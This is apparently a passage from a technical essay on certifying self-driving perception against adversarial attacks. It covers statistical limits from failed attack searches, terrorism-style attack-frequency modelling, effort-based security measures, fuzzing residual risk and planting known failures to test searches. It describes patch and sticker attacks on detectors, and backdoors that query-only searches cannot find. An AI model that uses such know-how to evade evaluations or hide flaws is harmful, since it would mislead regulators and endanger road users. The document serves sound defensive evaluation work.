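(1 − q)p₀ + qp₁

Road tests estimate p₀ but provide no information about q or p₁. If p₀ is one in a million and p₁ is 90%, as with the sticker pattern in the earlier example, attacks cause as many missed signs as everything else combined once q reaches about 1.1 in a million. For a fleet that makes ten million approaches a year, that is eleven attacked approaches. An attack at a junction that a hundred of the fleet's cars pass each day would reach that number in less than three hours.

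A manufacturer that adds a defence has to measure p₀ again. The patch defence PAD, for example, tended to mistake people for patches, which would matter even without an attack.

### One fixed artefact

Once somebody has printed a poster, its design no longer changes. Light, weather, distance and speed still vary from one pass to the next, so the chance that the poster works is an ordinary proportion, and the zero-failure rule applies to it. If the car handles 300 independent passes correctly, the upper limit on that chance at 95% confidence is

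1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. This holds however clever the designer was, because the test used the finished design.

Small tests give much weaker limits. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, 2026) tested patches worn by pedestrians against a driving agent in the CARLA simulator. With one pedestrian, the attack failed in all ten runs. If the runs were independent, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

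The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of driving scenarios, a patch clearly impaired object detection in a scenario called "Opposing Passing" but barely affected it in right turns. A camouflage pattern did the reverse. A tester who recorded mostly right turns would have thought the patch nearly harmless.

An attacker may also be able to choose the conditions. A poster might work on 40% of approaches when low sun is behind the sign and never otherwise. If low sun occurs on 2% of approaches, the poster's average success rate is 0.8%, so the claim "below 1%" is true, but an attacker who puts it up only when the sun is low behind the sign will succeed 40% of the time. To rule this out, the manufacturer would have to run 300 passes with each poster in low sun, and another 300 in every other condition an attacker could wait for.

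### A list of artefacts

Suppose the manufacturer now tests 50 posters with 300 passes each. An attacker who knows the list will use the best poster on it, so the manufacturer needs a limit that holds for all 50 at once. Fifty separate 95% limits don't provide one. If every poster worked on 1% of approaches, two or three of them would probably have no successes in 300 passes, and their limits would be too low.

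The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated 5% chance of error among the posters, leaving 0.1% for each. For a poster that never worked, the limit becomes

1 − (0.05/50)^(1/300) ≈ 0.0228

or about 2.3%. The chance that any of the 50 limits is wrong is at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%, even if similar posters tend to work on the same passes. A poster that worked once in its 300 passes gets a limit of about 3.0%. To bring the limit for a clean record back down to 1%, the manufacturer needs about 690 passes per poster, or 34,400 in total instead of 15,000.

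The manufacturer can avoid the correction by committing in advance to pass the car only if no poster works on any of the 15,000 test approaches. If any poster works on 1% of approaches or more, the car has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a pass supports the 1% limit for the whole list. But a good car will probably fail. If each poster works on one approach in a thousand, the chance that none works in all 15,000 is about one in three million.

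The corrected limit rises only slowly as the list grows. With 5,000 posters and 300 clean passes each, it is 3.8%. The main obstacle is the number of passes, because every poster needs its own. A sticker made of 10 × 10 squares, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰. A limit of 1% for all of them would take only about 7,200 clean passes per pattern, but nobody can test 10³⁰ patterns.

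The limits for one poster and for the list don't cover artefact 51, because the attacker doesn't draw it at random from the source of the first 50 and may well design it because those 50 failed. The next attack also need not use a new pattern. A list of single patches would not have included the attack in which Jamshidiyan Tehrani had two pedestrians carry patches and move in coordination. That attack brought the simulated car to a full stop in up to 50% of runs, although one pedestrian had never succeeded and neither had two standing still.

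### When an artefact counts as working

These limits also depend on what the tester counts as a successful attack. A poster may disturb the detector without changing what the car does, and a car that runs a stop sign crashes only if another road user is in its path. A detector's average precision can therefore be a poor guide to how an attack affects driving.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) measured both detection precision and driving safety on 600 recorded road scenes. They used two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, that locate objects with a pair of cameras. A planner then used the detections to look for a path to a point 15 metres away, in the same lane or a neighbouring one. The "safe driving rate" is the share of scenes in which the planner found a collision-free path. The table gives the results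 for staying in lane, with average precision for the easiest objects.

| Detector and attack | Average precision, before and after | Safe driving rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DSGN, tiny changes to every pixel | 70.94 → 21.99 | 95.8% → 96.0% |
| DSGN, patch ahead of the car | 70.94 → 64.96 | 95.8% → 95.8% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch ahead of the car | 56.47 → 47.82 | 95.3% → 54.7% |

The attack on every pixel reduced DSGN's precision by more than two thirds but made no difference to driving in this test. A stronger version reduced precision almost to zero, but the collision rate when changing to the right lane rose only from 1.7% to 3.6%. The patch reduced Stereo R-CNN's precision by less than nine points, yet the safe driving rate fell by more than 40 points.

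Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to ghost objects, which the detector reports where nothing exists. Changes to every pixel tended to produce ghosts at the roadside, where they lowered precision but did not block the car. The patch produced a ghost wherever the attacker placed it, including in the car's path. Across the three manoeuvres, Stereo R-CNN's safe driving rate was 88.1% without any attack. With a randomly placed patch, the rate was 74.4% when the patch was on the side the car was heading for and 90.1% when it was not.

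Most of the fall to 54.7% came from scenes where the planner found no path, rather than from collisions. It found a path in only 57.5% of scenes, down from 96.4%, and 4.7% of those paths led to a collision, up from 1.1%. A car without a path might stop, which is dangerous in moving traffic but a different kind of failure from driving into something. The planner also received only one set of detections per scene, so the experiment doesn't show whether a car would recover a moment later.

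Other tests also found that attack success rates did not match the effect on driving. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four planners that turn camera images directly into a path. On one recorded drive, a patch with a random texture had a 100% "attack success rate" against one planner without changing its collision rate. A patch optimised to cause collisions had a 100% success rate against all four, but even for the two planners it affected most, the collision rate rose only from 16.7% to 33.3%. The published collision rates for that drive are all multiples of one twelfth, so they may come from as few as a dozen situations.

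*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included, and another in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. A detector's error rate therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the accident rate.

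To make a claim about the vehicle, a manufacturer should count what the vehicle does. If the car stops on all 300 passes, the chance that this poster makes it run the sign is below about 1%, whether the car detected the sign by camera or got its location from the map. But if it relied on the map, the result doesn't carry over to a temporary stop sign at roadworks.

### How often will anyone attack?

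An overall accident rate from attacks also requires the frequency of attacks. Terrorism analysts have argued for years about whether anyone can estimate such a frequency. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, set out the standard formula:

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S|A) is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and C is the loss if it succeeds. For a car, tests with fixed artefacts provide part of the estimate of P(S|A), and crash data can help estimate C. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that P(A) is generally considered the hardest of the three to estimate.

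They were defending the method used in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism assessment. A National Research Council committee had criticised the method in 2008 for estimating terrorists' decisions in much the same way as equipment failures. The committee wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent opponents who watch American defences and choose whatever best serves their aims.

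Ezell and colleagues' best argument is that governments make decisions about attacks anyway, and that words express likelihood worse than numbers do. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a 65% chance. The State Department had understood the chance to be considerably lower, and when Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

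They also point out that experts can often rank attacks even when they can't give absolute probabilities. To account for opponents who adapt, they propose estimating probabilities for the current defences and re-estimating them when the defences change. They add that analysts shouldn't assume terrorists respond to every new defence, because it is nearly impossible to find out whether terrorists have noticed one.

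### When the opponent knows more than the analyst

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that attack probabilities differ in kind from earthquake probabilities because an attacker may react to the estimate. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because they are probably well defended and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work. The attacks rated most likely then never happen. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they consider most likely to succeed, and any ranking would then be self-fulfilling.

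Brown and Cox also show that P(S|A) depends on the attacker's patience. An attacker who waits for good conditions will succeed more often than one who attacks at once, just as the owner of the low-sun poster succeeds more often on clear evenings.

Their most important example doesn't require the attacker to see the estimate at all. Attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts attack B and defends against it alone. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work, and will then switch to A if B turns out to be hopeless. Their figures give the following expected deaths:

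| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both would work.) Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the possibilities the defender can't exclude and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that means defending against both.

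Somebody who owns the same model of car can test a sticker on a quiet road before using it, so a manufacturer should not assume that attackers know as little as the one in the first row. In the last row, there is a 28% chance that neither attack would work, and an attacker who discovers this gives up. Evidence that convinces attackers their stickers will fail could therefore reduce the number of attacks.

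Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox invented the following figures to show how.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A within each group, and looks less effective overall only because the skilled attackers have mostly used A. A defender who sees only the last row would therefore strengthen the defences against A. If that drives everyone to B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles. A car maker's incident log would have the same problem if it combined attacks by unskilled people with marker pens and attacks by engineers with a copy of the detector.

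Brown and Cox (2011) report in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the counterexample, but it doesn't show how often the standard formula goes wrong in practice. Robust optimisation also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide which possibilities to list. If the list is too short, the defence may fail, and if it includes everything imaginable, the defender may spend heavily against attackers who don't exist.

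### Modelling the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis is an attempt to keep using probabilities when the opponent can respond. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) traces it to 2009 work by David Ríos Insua and colleagues and presents it as an answer to the faults of both conventional risk analysis and game theory. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that if an intelligent adversary can observe a decision, the probability of an attack must depend on that decision.

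*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how to estimate the probability of an attack when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants or believes. The analyst writes down probability distributions for both. A computer then repeatedly draws one possible attacker from these distributions and works out which attack would suit that attacker best. If a poster is the best choice for 200 of 1,000 simulated attackers, the estimated probability of a poster attack is 20%. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies a version of this method to attackers who can see the defences first. In that version, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each possible defence and then choose the one with the best expected result.

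Suppose, using invented numbers, that simulated pranksters value stopping a robotaxi at between 0 and 1,000 dollars, with every value equally likely, and that making a poster and risking arrest costs each of them the equivalent of 200 dollars. If the poster works 80% of the time, an attack is worthwhile for those who value success at more than 250 dollars, so 75% attack and 60% of all the pranksters succeed. If a defence cuts the poster's success rate to 25%, an attack is worthwhile only for those who value success at more than 800 dollars, so 20% attack and 5% of all the pranksters succeed. An analyst who assumed that 75% would still attack would have predicted that 19% of all the pranksters would succeed, and so would have undervalued the defence.

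The weakness is that the result depends on the assumed motives. If pranksters instead value a successful attack at up to 10,000 dollars, the same defence reduces successes only from 78% to 23%, because it deters hardly anyone. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution over the opponent's actions is the hardest input to obtain, and that the analyst may not know how the opponent makes decisions. They defend the method by arguing that game theory has worse problems, since it often assumes that opponents know each other's beliefs, calculate perfectly and do the most damaging thing possible.

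Brown and Cox don't claim that modelling what an attacker might learn is impossible. They disagree with adversarial risk analysts about what the defender should do when it doesn't know which row of the table on expected deaths applies. The analysts would assign a probability to each row. If only the first two rows were possible, defending against B alone would be the better choice for anyone who considered the first row more than 37.5% likely. Brown and Cox would not base the decision on such an estimate and would defend against both.

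### A manufacturer with almost no attack records

A car maker can apply the zero-failure rule to attacks themselves only if attacks come at a steady rate and the cars detect every one. Under those conditions, 300 million miles without a known attack would support a claim that the rate is below one per hundred million miles. But a car that misses a sign may not record that anything was there, and one set of instructions published online could change the rate within days.

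Ezell and colleagues' approach is still useful for ranking attacks by likelihood. A manufacturer can reasonably expect people to knock over stop signs more often than they use optimised stickers. It can date that judgement and revise it when somebody publishes a tool for making the stickers. Adversarial risk analysis can help the manufacturer compare defences and find out which assumptions about attackers change the choice. But there are no records to check the model against, so an accident rate calculated from it would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions about attackers' motives.

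The manufacturer can avoid guessing how often attacks occur by stating how often they would have to occur to matter. In the stop-sign example, eleven attacked approaches out of ten million would double the number of missed signs. An insurer or regulator can judge whether that many attacks are plausible without agreeing on a probability.

Brown and Cox's preference for resilience over prediction also suggests measures that need no estimate of P(A). An operator could compare the signs its cars report with those on its map, and send the fleet around any junction where a sign seems to have disappeared. In the earlier example, a pattern that stayed up for a week caused about 630 missed signs. Rerouting the cars after one day would have reduced that to about 90.

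## What does an unsuccessful search for attacks prove?

A manufacturer that cannot estimate how often people will attack its cars can still try to measure how hard an attack would be. It can give testers a search budget, ask them to find an attack artefact that makes perception fail, and record how much of the budget they use. If the testers find nothing, the manufacturer would like to conclude that an attacker with a smaller budget will probably find nothing either.

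### Measuring security by effort

The idea of measuring security this way comes from reliability engineers. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) objected to the ratings of the time, such as those in the US government's "Orange Book", because they graded the safeguards in a system's design. A system with a higher grade might be less likely to be breached, but nobody could use the grade to predict how it would behave under attack. The researchers wanted a measure of behaviour, like a failure rate, and built it by treating a security breach as analogous to a failure, a vulnerability to a fault, and the population of attackers to the conditions of use.

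Time was the hardest part of the analogy, because even a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, hours, skill, experience, and practice on another copy of the system, such as a car of the same model in the attacker's garage. Some of this effort can't be measured in time. The chance that a bribe works depends on its size, and an engineer who accepts one might hand over the network's weights in a minute.

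Let E be the effort that the next breach requires. The probability that the system withstands an effort e is then

R(e) = P(E > e)

In the simplest case, each hour of effort has the same small chance λ of producing a breach, whatever has happened before. Then R(e) = exp(−λe), the average effort to a breach is 1/λ, and the zero-failure rule applies with hours in place of trials. If testers search for 150 hours without success, λ is below 3/150, or 2% per hour, at 95% confidence. Finding an attack would then take at least 50 hours of such searching on average.

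This measure doesn't require knowing the frequency of attacks, which is hard to estimate, as the previous section showed. Littlewood and colleagues treat the number of breaches that a given effort produces as a property of the system, and the effort that attackers spend over time as a property of its environment. An owner still needs both to estimate the chance of a breach within ten years.

### Why the chance per hour may not stay constant

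Littlewood and colleagues questioned whether λ is constant. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so the chance of success per hour should fall as the good ideas run out. But attackers also learn from their failures, which should make it rise. The researchers thought the two effects might roughly cancel and wanted experiments to test this.

When an attacker guesses a password without repeating a guess, the chance of success rises with each failure. With a four-digit code, the first guess has one chance in 10,000 of being right. After 9,000 wrong guesses, the next has one in 1,000. The attacker has not broken in yet but could already sell the list of wrong codes. A record of stickers that failed on a particular car could be useful to an attacker in the same way.

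A more serious problem is that attackers invent new methods. In reliability work, the possible inputs are known in principle, and the operating conditions give them fairly stable probabilities. An attacker drops methods that no longer look promising and may devise one that neither the attacker nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never has the fixed pattern of use on which reliability estimates depend. They also suggested that R(e) might never fall to zero, because some systems may withstand unlimited effort.

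If λ is constant and the same for everyone, a hundred testers working one hour each provide the same evidence as one tester working a hundred hours. Littlewood and colleagues called this model very naive. A hundred beginners might all try the same three stickers, while one specialist could spend the hundred hours building a better search program.

They advised starting with systems that need only modest security, since only those would be breached often enough to study. Reliability engineers had already struggled to demonstrate extremely low failure rates for software. A manufacturer that expects its testers to find no attacks will have the least data for estimating how secure its system is.

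### Students against a Unix network

Part of the same group soon tried to collect such data. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which final-year computer engineering students at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg attacked a working network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server. The students had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations but not to the server. Twenty-two came to the briefing and 13 took an active part. Each was to spend three to five working days on the attacks. Over seven weeks they filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

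About two thirds of the methods were standard. All nine attackers who tried restarting a workstation in a mode that gives full control to whoever is sitting at it succeeded, and seven of them went on to take over the server. Four of the six attackers who ran a publicly available password-guessing program reported success. One attacker recorded other users' keystrokes and collected 28 passwords, including the system administrator's. The administrator noticed hardly any of these attacks.

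Olovsson and colleagues wanted to measure effort as a single number but didn't get one. One password-guessing run lasted about 24 hours on all 22 workstations. That could count as one day, 528 machine-hours, or the much shorter time the attacker spent setting it up. It is also unclear how much effort to add for a program that someone else wrote and gave away. Some students reported the time they spent planning, and others only their time at the keyboard. One student had to look up the restart procedure in manuals and took much longer than most of the others. The researchers had chosen students with similar backgrounds to avoid such differences.

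The pilot also recorded why the students stopped searching. Many saw no point in continuing once they controlled the server, and some were disappointed that it had been so easy. Very few tried anything more after one or two breaches, and in general they didn't try methods they hadn't imagined when the experiment began. Olovsson and colleagues remark that this behaviour was probably realistic, but it means that when the reports stopped, that was not evidence that no vulnerabilities remained. A car maker should ask whether its testers stopped because they had run out of ideas or because the contract ended.

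Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) later found more order in the data. Their paper, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, divides attacks into a learning phase, a standard phase in which attackers use known methods, and an innovative phase in which they have to devise new ones. They expected success to be unlikely in the learning and innovative phases and considerably more likely in the standard phase. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if λ were constant. If the average were four hours, about 5% of the gaps would be longer than twelve hours, and an attacker who had already worked for twelve hours without success could still expect to need another four.

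*A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments* (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997) describes a student exercise of this type that lasted about four weeks and took 40 to 80 hours. The students started with no special knowledge of security. They had to report how much effort each intrusion took, and the researchers used these reports for modelling.

The exponential result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use reliability methods, but modest. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, which is based on two such experiments, claims only that an exponential model of the standard phase is "not improbable". The data could be compatible with other distributions too. More importantly, a manufacturer that has protected its cars against every published sticker has removed the standard phase, leaving only the innovative phase, to which the exponential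 result does not apply.

Later research on measuring security did not fill this gap. In *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed 90 papers from 1981 to 2008. He found that researchers had seldom validated their methods against empirical data or compared them with one another, so it remained unclear whether the methods measured the security of real systems. This doesn't refute the effort model, but it means that an unusually large part of the model's support comes from a few groups of students on Unix machines.

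### A defender with ten thousand times the effort

Even if λ were constant and everybody searched in the same way, defenders would have a problem. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) illustrates it with a large software product that has a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year, while the defender gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

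The attacker's expected number of finds in a year is

1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1

so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The defender, with ten thousand times as many hours, finds about 10,000 bugs. This is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed any particular bug that the attacker finds.

Suppose the defender repairs all 10,000. The attacker's chance of finding a bug in the next year falls from 63.2% to 62.8%. To reduce it to 10%, the defender would have to find and repair almost nine tenths of the million bugs, which would take about 225 years at the same rate.

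The defender's trouble in this example comes from the number of bugs, and the search revealed it by finding so many. An empty search would have been very good news. If 10 million hours had turned up nothing, the chance of finding any bug at all would be below 3 in 10 million per hour, at 95% confidence. An attacker with 1,000 hours would then succeed with a probability of at most 0.03%. In general, if testers search for T hours without success and an attacker searches in the same way for a much shorter time t, the attacker's chance of success is at most about

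3t / T

at 95% confidence. Manufacturers can afford many more hours than most attackers, so this looks like a practical way to protect a car. It depends on the words "in the same way".

### A stop sign and five parameters

PARAPET (2022), a study by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, applied a search of this kind to stop-sign recognition in vehicle perception. The search varied five attack parameters, and the study covered two protections. One search ran for 150 steps, at about an hour per step, without finding a successful attack. The study also included a check on a real vehicle.

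By the formula above, an attacker limited to five such steps would have at most about a 10% chance of success. But a search program typically uses the results so far to choose the next step, so its 150 steps are not repetitions of one experiment with a constant chance of success.

If the program had instead chosen all 150 settings at random, the result would support the claim that fewer than 2% of the possible settings work. With ten possible values for each of the five parameters, there would be 100,000 settings, of which up to 2,000 could still be successful attacks. A guided search may be much better than a random one at finding these attacks if settings close to a successful one also lower the detector's confidence, because the program can use those drops to choose what to try next. But if the successful settings are isolated, like the error sequences that made simulated planners crash,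 nearby settings give the program no guidance. It may then do worse than a random search, because it may spend its steps refining a setting that does not become a successful attack.

Any estimate of the attacker's difficulty based on those steps therefore assumes that the attacker varies the same five parameters and chooses new settings in a similar way. Checking the result on a real vehicle makes it more believable for the settings tested, but doesn't cover other parameters an attacker may think of, such as the coordinated movement that made the pedestrian patches work in simulation. More trials with a single pedestrian would not have revealed that attack, however many were run.

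If one hour of the attacker's search is equivalent to k hours of the tester's, the limit on the attacker's chance of success becomes about 3kt/T, as long as this is small. With T = 150 and t = 5, k = 1 gives the 10% above. With k = 20, the more exact limit, 1 − exp(−3kt/T), is 86%. For a failure that the tester's method cannot reach, k is infinite. The tester's record contains no information about k because it covers only the tester's hours.

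### What software testers can say after an empty search

Software engineers have a well-developed theory of unsuccessful searches. They test programs by fuzzing, or running them on millions of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. When a long run produces no crash, an engineer deciding whether to stop would like to know the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input would reveal a bug.

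The usual starting point is an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It applies equally to butterflies. A collector who has caught 1,000 of them, including 20 species represented by a single specimen, can estimate that the next butterfly has a 2% chance of belonging to a new species. With n specimens and f₁ species seen exactly once, the estimate is

f₁ / n

We can imagine that the collector caught any one of the n = 1,000 butterflies last. It would have been a new species only if the collection held no other specimen of the same species, which is true of 20 of the 1,000.

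For a program, a "species" can be the path that an input takes through the code, with each new kind of crash also counting as a new species. If 50 paths have each occurred only once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input produces a new species is about one in 20,000. The chance that it reveals a new bug cannot be larger than this, because a new bug would count as a new species. This gives the engineer an estimated upper limit on the residual risk even if no bug has been found.

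The argument about the last butterfly works only if the order of the catches doesn't matter, as with independent draws from one distribution. Plain random fuzzing meets this condition, but most modern fuzzers don't, because they keep any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it to create more inputs.

Suppose a bug lies behind three checks, and a random input has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing each. Random testing would need a billion inputs on average to reach the bug. A fuzzer that learns from its results finds an input that passes the first check after about a thousand attempts. It then varies only the rest of that input, passes the second check after about another thousand, and passes the third after a final thousand or so. As it passes the first two checks, the chance that the next input triggers the bug rises from one in a billion to one in a million and then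 to one in a thousand. A perfect calculation of the residual risk at the start would therefore have given one in a billion, even though the fuzzer needed only about 3,000 inputs to reach the bug.

Marcel Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz named this effect adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that estimates designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer learns. An engineer who relies on these estimates may stop far too early, because reaching the intended level of risk would take many times as long. The paper proposes two new classes of estimator that account for the bias.

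In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Böhme and two colleagues used the record of a learning fuzzer to simulate many random runs, estimated how fast each would reach new code, and extrapolated from the trend. For four of the five programs they tested, their error was at least ten times smaller than the existing method's. This helps an engineer decide whether another day of fuzzing is worthwhile, but the method predicts new code reached rather than bugs found.

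### From one fuzzer to another attacker

A program that optimises a sticker by following a detector's confidence score also learns as it goes, so its early failures understate what it will achieve later. Testers can allow for this by recording the confidence score as well as successes and failures. Suppose two searches have each used 150 steps without hiding a stop sign, which the detector stops reporting at a confidence of 0.50. In the first search, confidence has stayed at 0.98. In the second, it has fallen steadily from 0.98 to 0.55. Both count as failures, but the second search is probably close to an attack. The first result is harder to interpret, because gradient masking can keep the score flat even when the network is fragile.

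The Good–Turing estimate itself is harder to transfer to a neural network, which performs nearly the same calculations on every image and so has no good equivalent of a path through the code. Researchers have tried counting the units that become active instead, but *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), by Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues, found that test sets activating more units tended to reveal fewer defects. A low rate of new activations would therefore be poor evidence of low residual risk.

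Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would cover only what this fuzzer would find if it kept running from its current state. Someone with a different fuzzer, other starting inputs or a copy of the source code has a different chance of success, which the corrections for adaptive bias don't account for. Similarly, an estimate based on a manufacturer's search for adversarial patches leaves out the chance that an attacker succeeds by shining a light on the sign.

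Extending the manufacturer's own search is an inefficient way to anticipate such an attacker. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Böhme and Brandon Falk found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within the same time may require doubling the number of machines. A different method might find those bugs with few machines. Experience with image classifiers suggests that such differences between searchers are common, since outsiders broke all thirteen defences that the designers themselves had attacked without success.

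### Planting failures to test the search

Testers can at least check how good their search is by planting known failures and seeing whether the search finds them. They then take the role of the all-knowing observer that Littlewood and colleagues imagined, who sees every breach during a security test, including those the owner misses. An owner who could compare his view with the observer's would learn whether it was too optimistic and could correct it.

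Olovsson and colleagues considered adding vulnerabilities to their network but decided against it, partly because the resulting data might be unrealistic. That was sensible for an experiment meant to record how attackers behave. Failures planted to measure the strength of a search need to resemble the failures that testers are worried about, even if they aren't typical of the system.

Roland Zimmermann, Wieland Brendel and two colleagues developed such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). It works on one clean image at a time:

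1. The tester creates many slightly changed copies of the image, all within the distance that the threat model allows.
2. The tester keeps most of the network but replaces its last layer with a new one that has only two possible answers.
3. Training teaches the new layer to give one answer for the clean image and most of the copies, and the other answer for one or a few copies near the edge of the allowed region.
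4. The attack then starts from the clean image and tries to change the answer.

The tester has just made sure that a successful attack exists, so a search that finds nothing is inadequate. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. The stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed. Running this test before publication would have shown a designer that an unsuccessful search was very weak evidence of robustness.

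A car maker could do something similar with stop signs. One team trains altered copies of the detector, each of which ignores stop signs with a particular sticker pattern. A second team gets the copies and the usual search budget, but not the patterns. The second team should also get some unaltered copies, without being told which they are, because people may search longer when they are sure there is something to find than when they suspect there isn't.

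Suppose the searchers find the planted failure in all of 60 independently prepared copies. By the zero-failure rule, their search misses fewer than 4.9% of failures of this kind, at 95% confidence. This gives an empty search on the real detector a definite value. Assume that the manufacturer had thought it as likely as not that the detector had such a failure. A search that finds 95% of them and comes back empty lowers that probability from 50% to

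(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 4.8%

If the searchers had found only 30% of the planted failures, their unsuccessful search would have lowered the probability that a successful attack exists from 50% to only 41%. A report of 150 hours without a success would be the same whether they had found many of the planted failures or few, so the share they found is more useful to know.

How widely the result applies depends on which failures the team plants. The backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues is also a planted failure, and under their assumptions no feasible search that only queries the network would find it. A team could correctly report that its search found all 60 sticker patterns and none of 60 such backdoors. Failures planted through training may also be easier to find than accidental ones, for instance if the altered network reacts strongly to anything that resembles the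 planted sticker.

To guard against this, the team can plant failures of many kinds and degrees of difficulty, including weaknesses that earlier attackers found in older versions of the software, and measure a detection rate for each kind. But the team can only plant kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Finding 60 out of 60 planted stickers does not measure how reliably the search would detect a failure caused by a coloured light shone on the sign.

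## Can a search budget and an acceptance probability form one pass/fail requirement?

A regulator could combine sampling with searching by drawing scenarios at random and having testers look for an attack in each one. The requirement might read as follows:

> With confidence 1 − α, a specified search with budget B finds a working attack artefact in at most a fraction p of scenarios drawn at random from a stated population.

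The budgeted attack success rate, r(B), is the share of scenarios in which the search would succeed. If n independent searches all fail to find an attack, the zero-failure rule supports the claim that r(B) is at most p, as long as (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. Here, one trial is a complete search in one scenario, for example 150 hours spent trying to hide the stop sign at one junction.

### Filling in the parameters

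The population needs a description precise enough to sample from. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying each performance requirement to a list of conditions. In its example, a detector must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away, under every condition in a given row of a table. The rows combine states of the camera, such as a scratched lens or a misplaced sensor. The paper's five groups of factors have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible combinations. Together they produce up to about 80 million situations, so a tester would have to sample them.

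One of their factors is "malicious attacks", which is either true or false. "True" could mean a teenager with a marker pen or an engineer with a month of computing time, so a budgeted requirement has to specify the search program and its version, the starting points, the attacker's access to the detector, what the attacker can physically change, and the number of steps and expert hours.

The requirement also has to define what counts as a working artefact. *D4+* (2025), a study of hostile driving manoeuvres, points out that an attacker may have several aims, such as causing a crash without being involved in it, whereas a safety test may only require that cars don't crash. At the crossroads, an artefact might count as working if it makes the car run the stop sign on at least one pass in ten.

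The last two numbers are p, the maximum share of vulnerable scenarios the regulator will accept, and α, the maximum probability it will accept of passing a system whose share is above p. A manufacturer can derive a target for ordinary failures from an accepted accident rate, but it can't derive p that way without knowing how often people will attack. The regulator therefore has to choose p as a matter of policy.

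### What a pass and a fail establish

With p and α both set to 5%, the test needs 59 scenarios. A system with a budgeted attack success rate above 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes the same kind of guarantee for robots and AI agents. Such a guarantee limits the chance of wrongly certifying a system under the tested conditions, but it does not give the probability that the system is safe or show that no attack exists.

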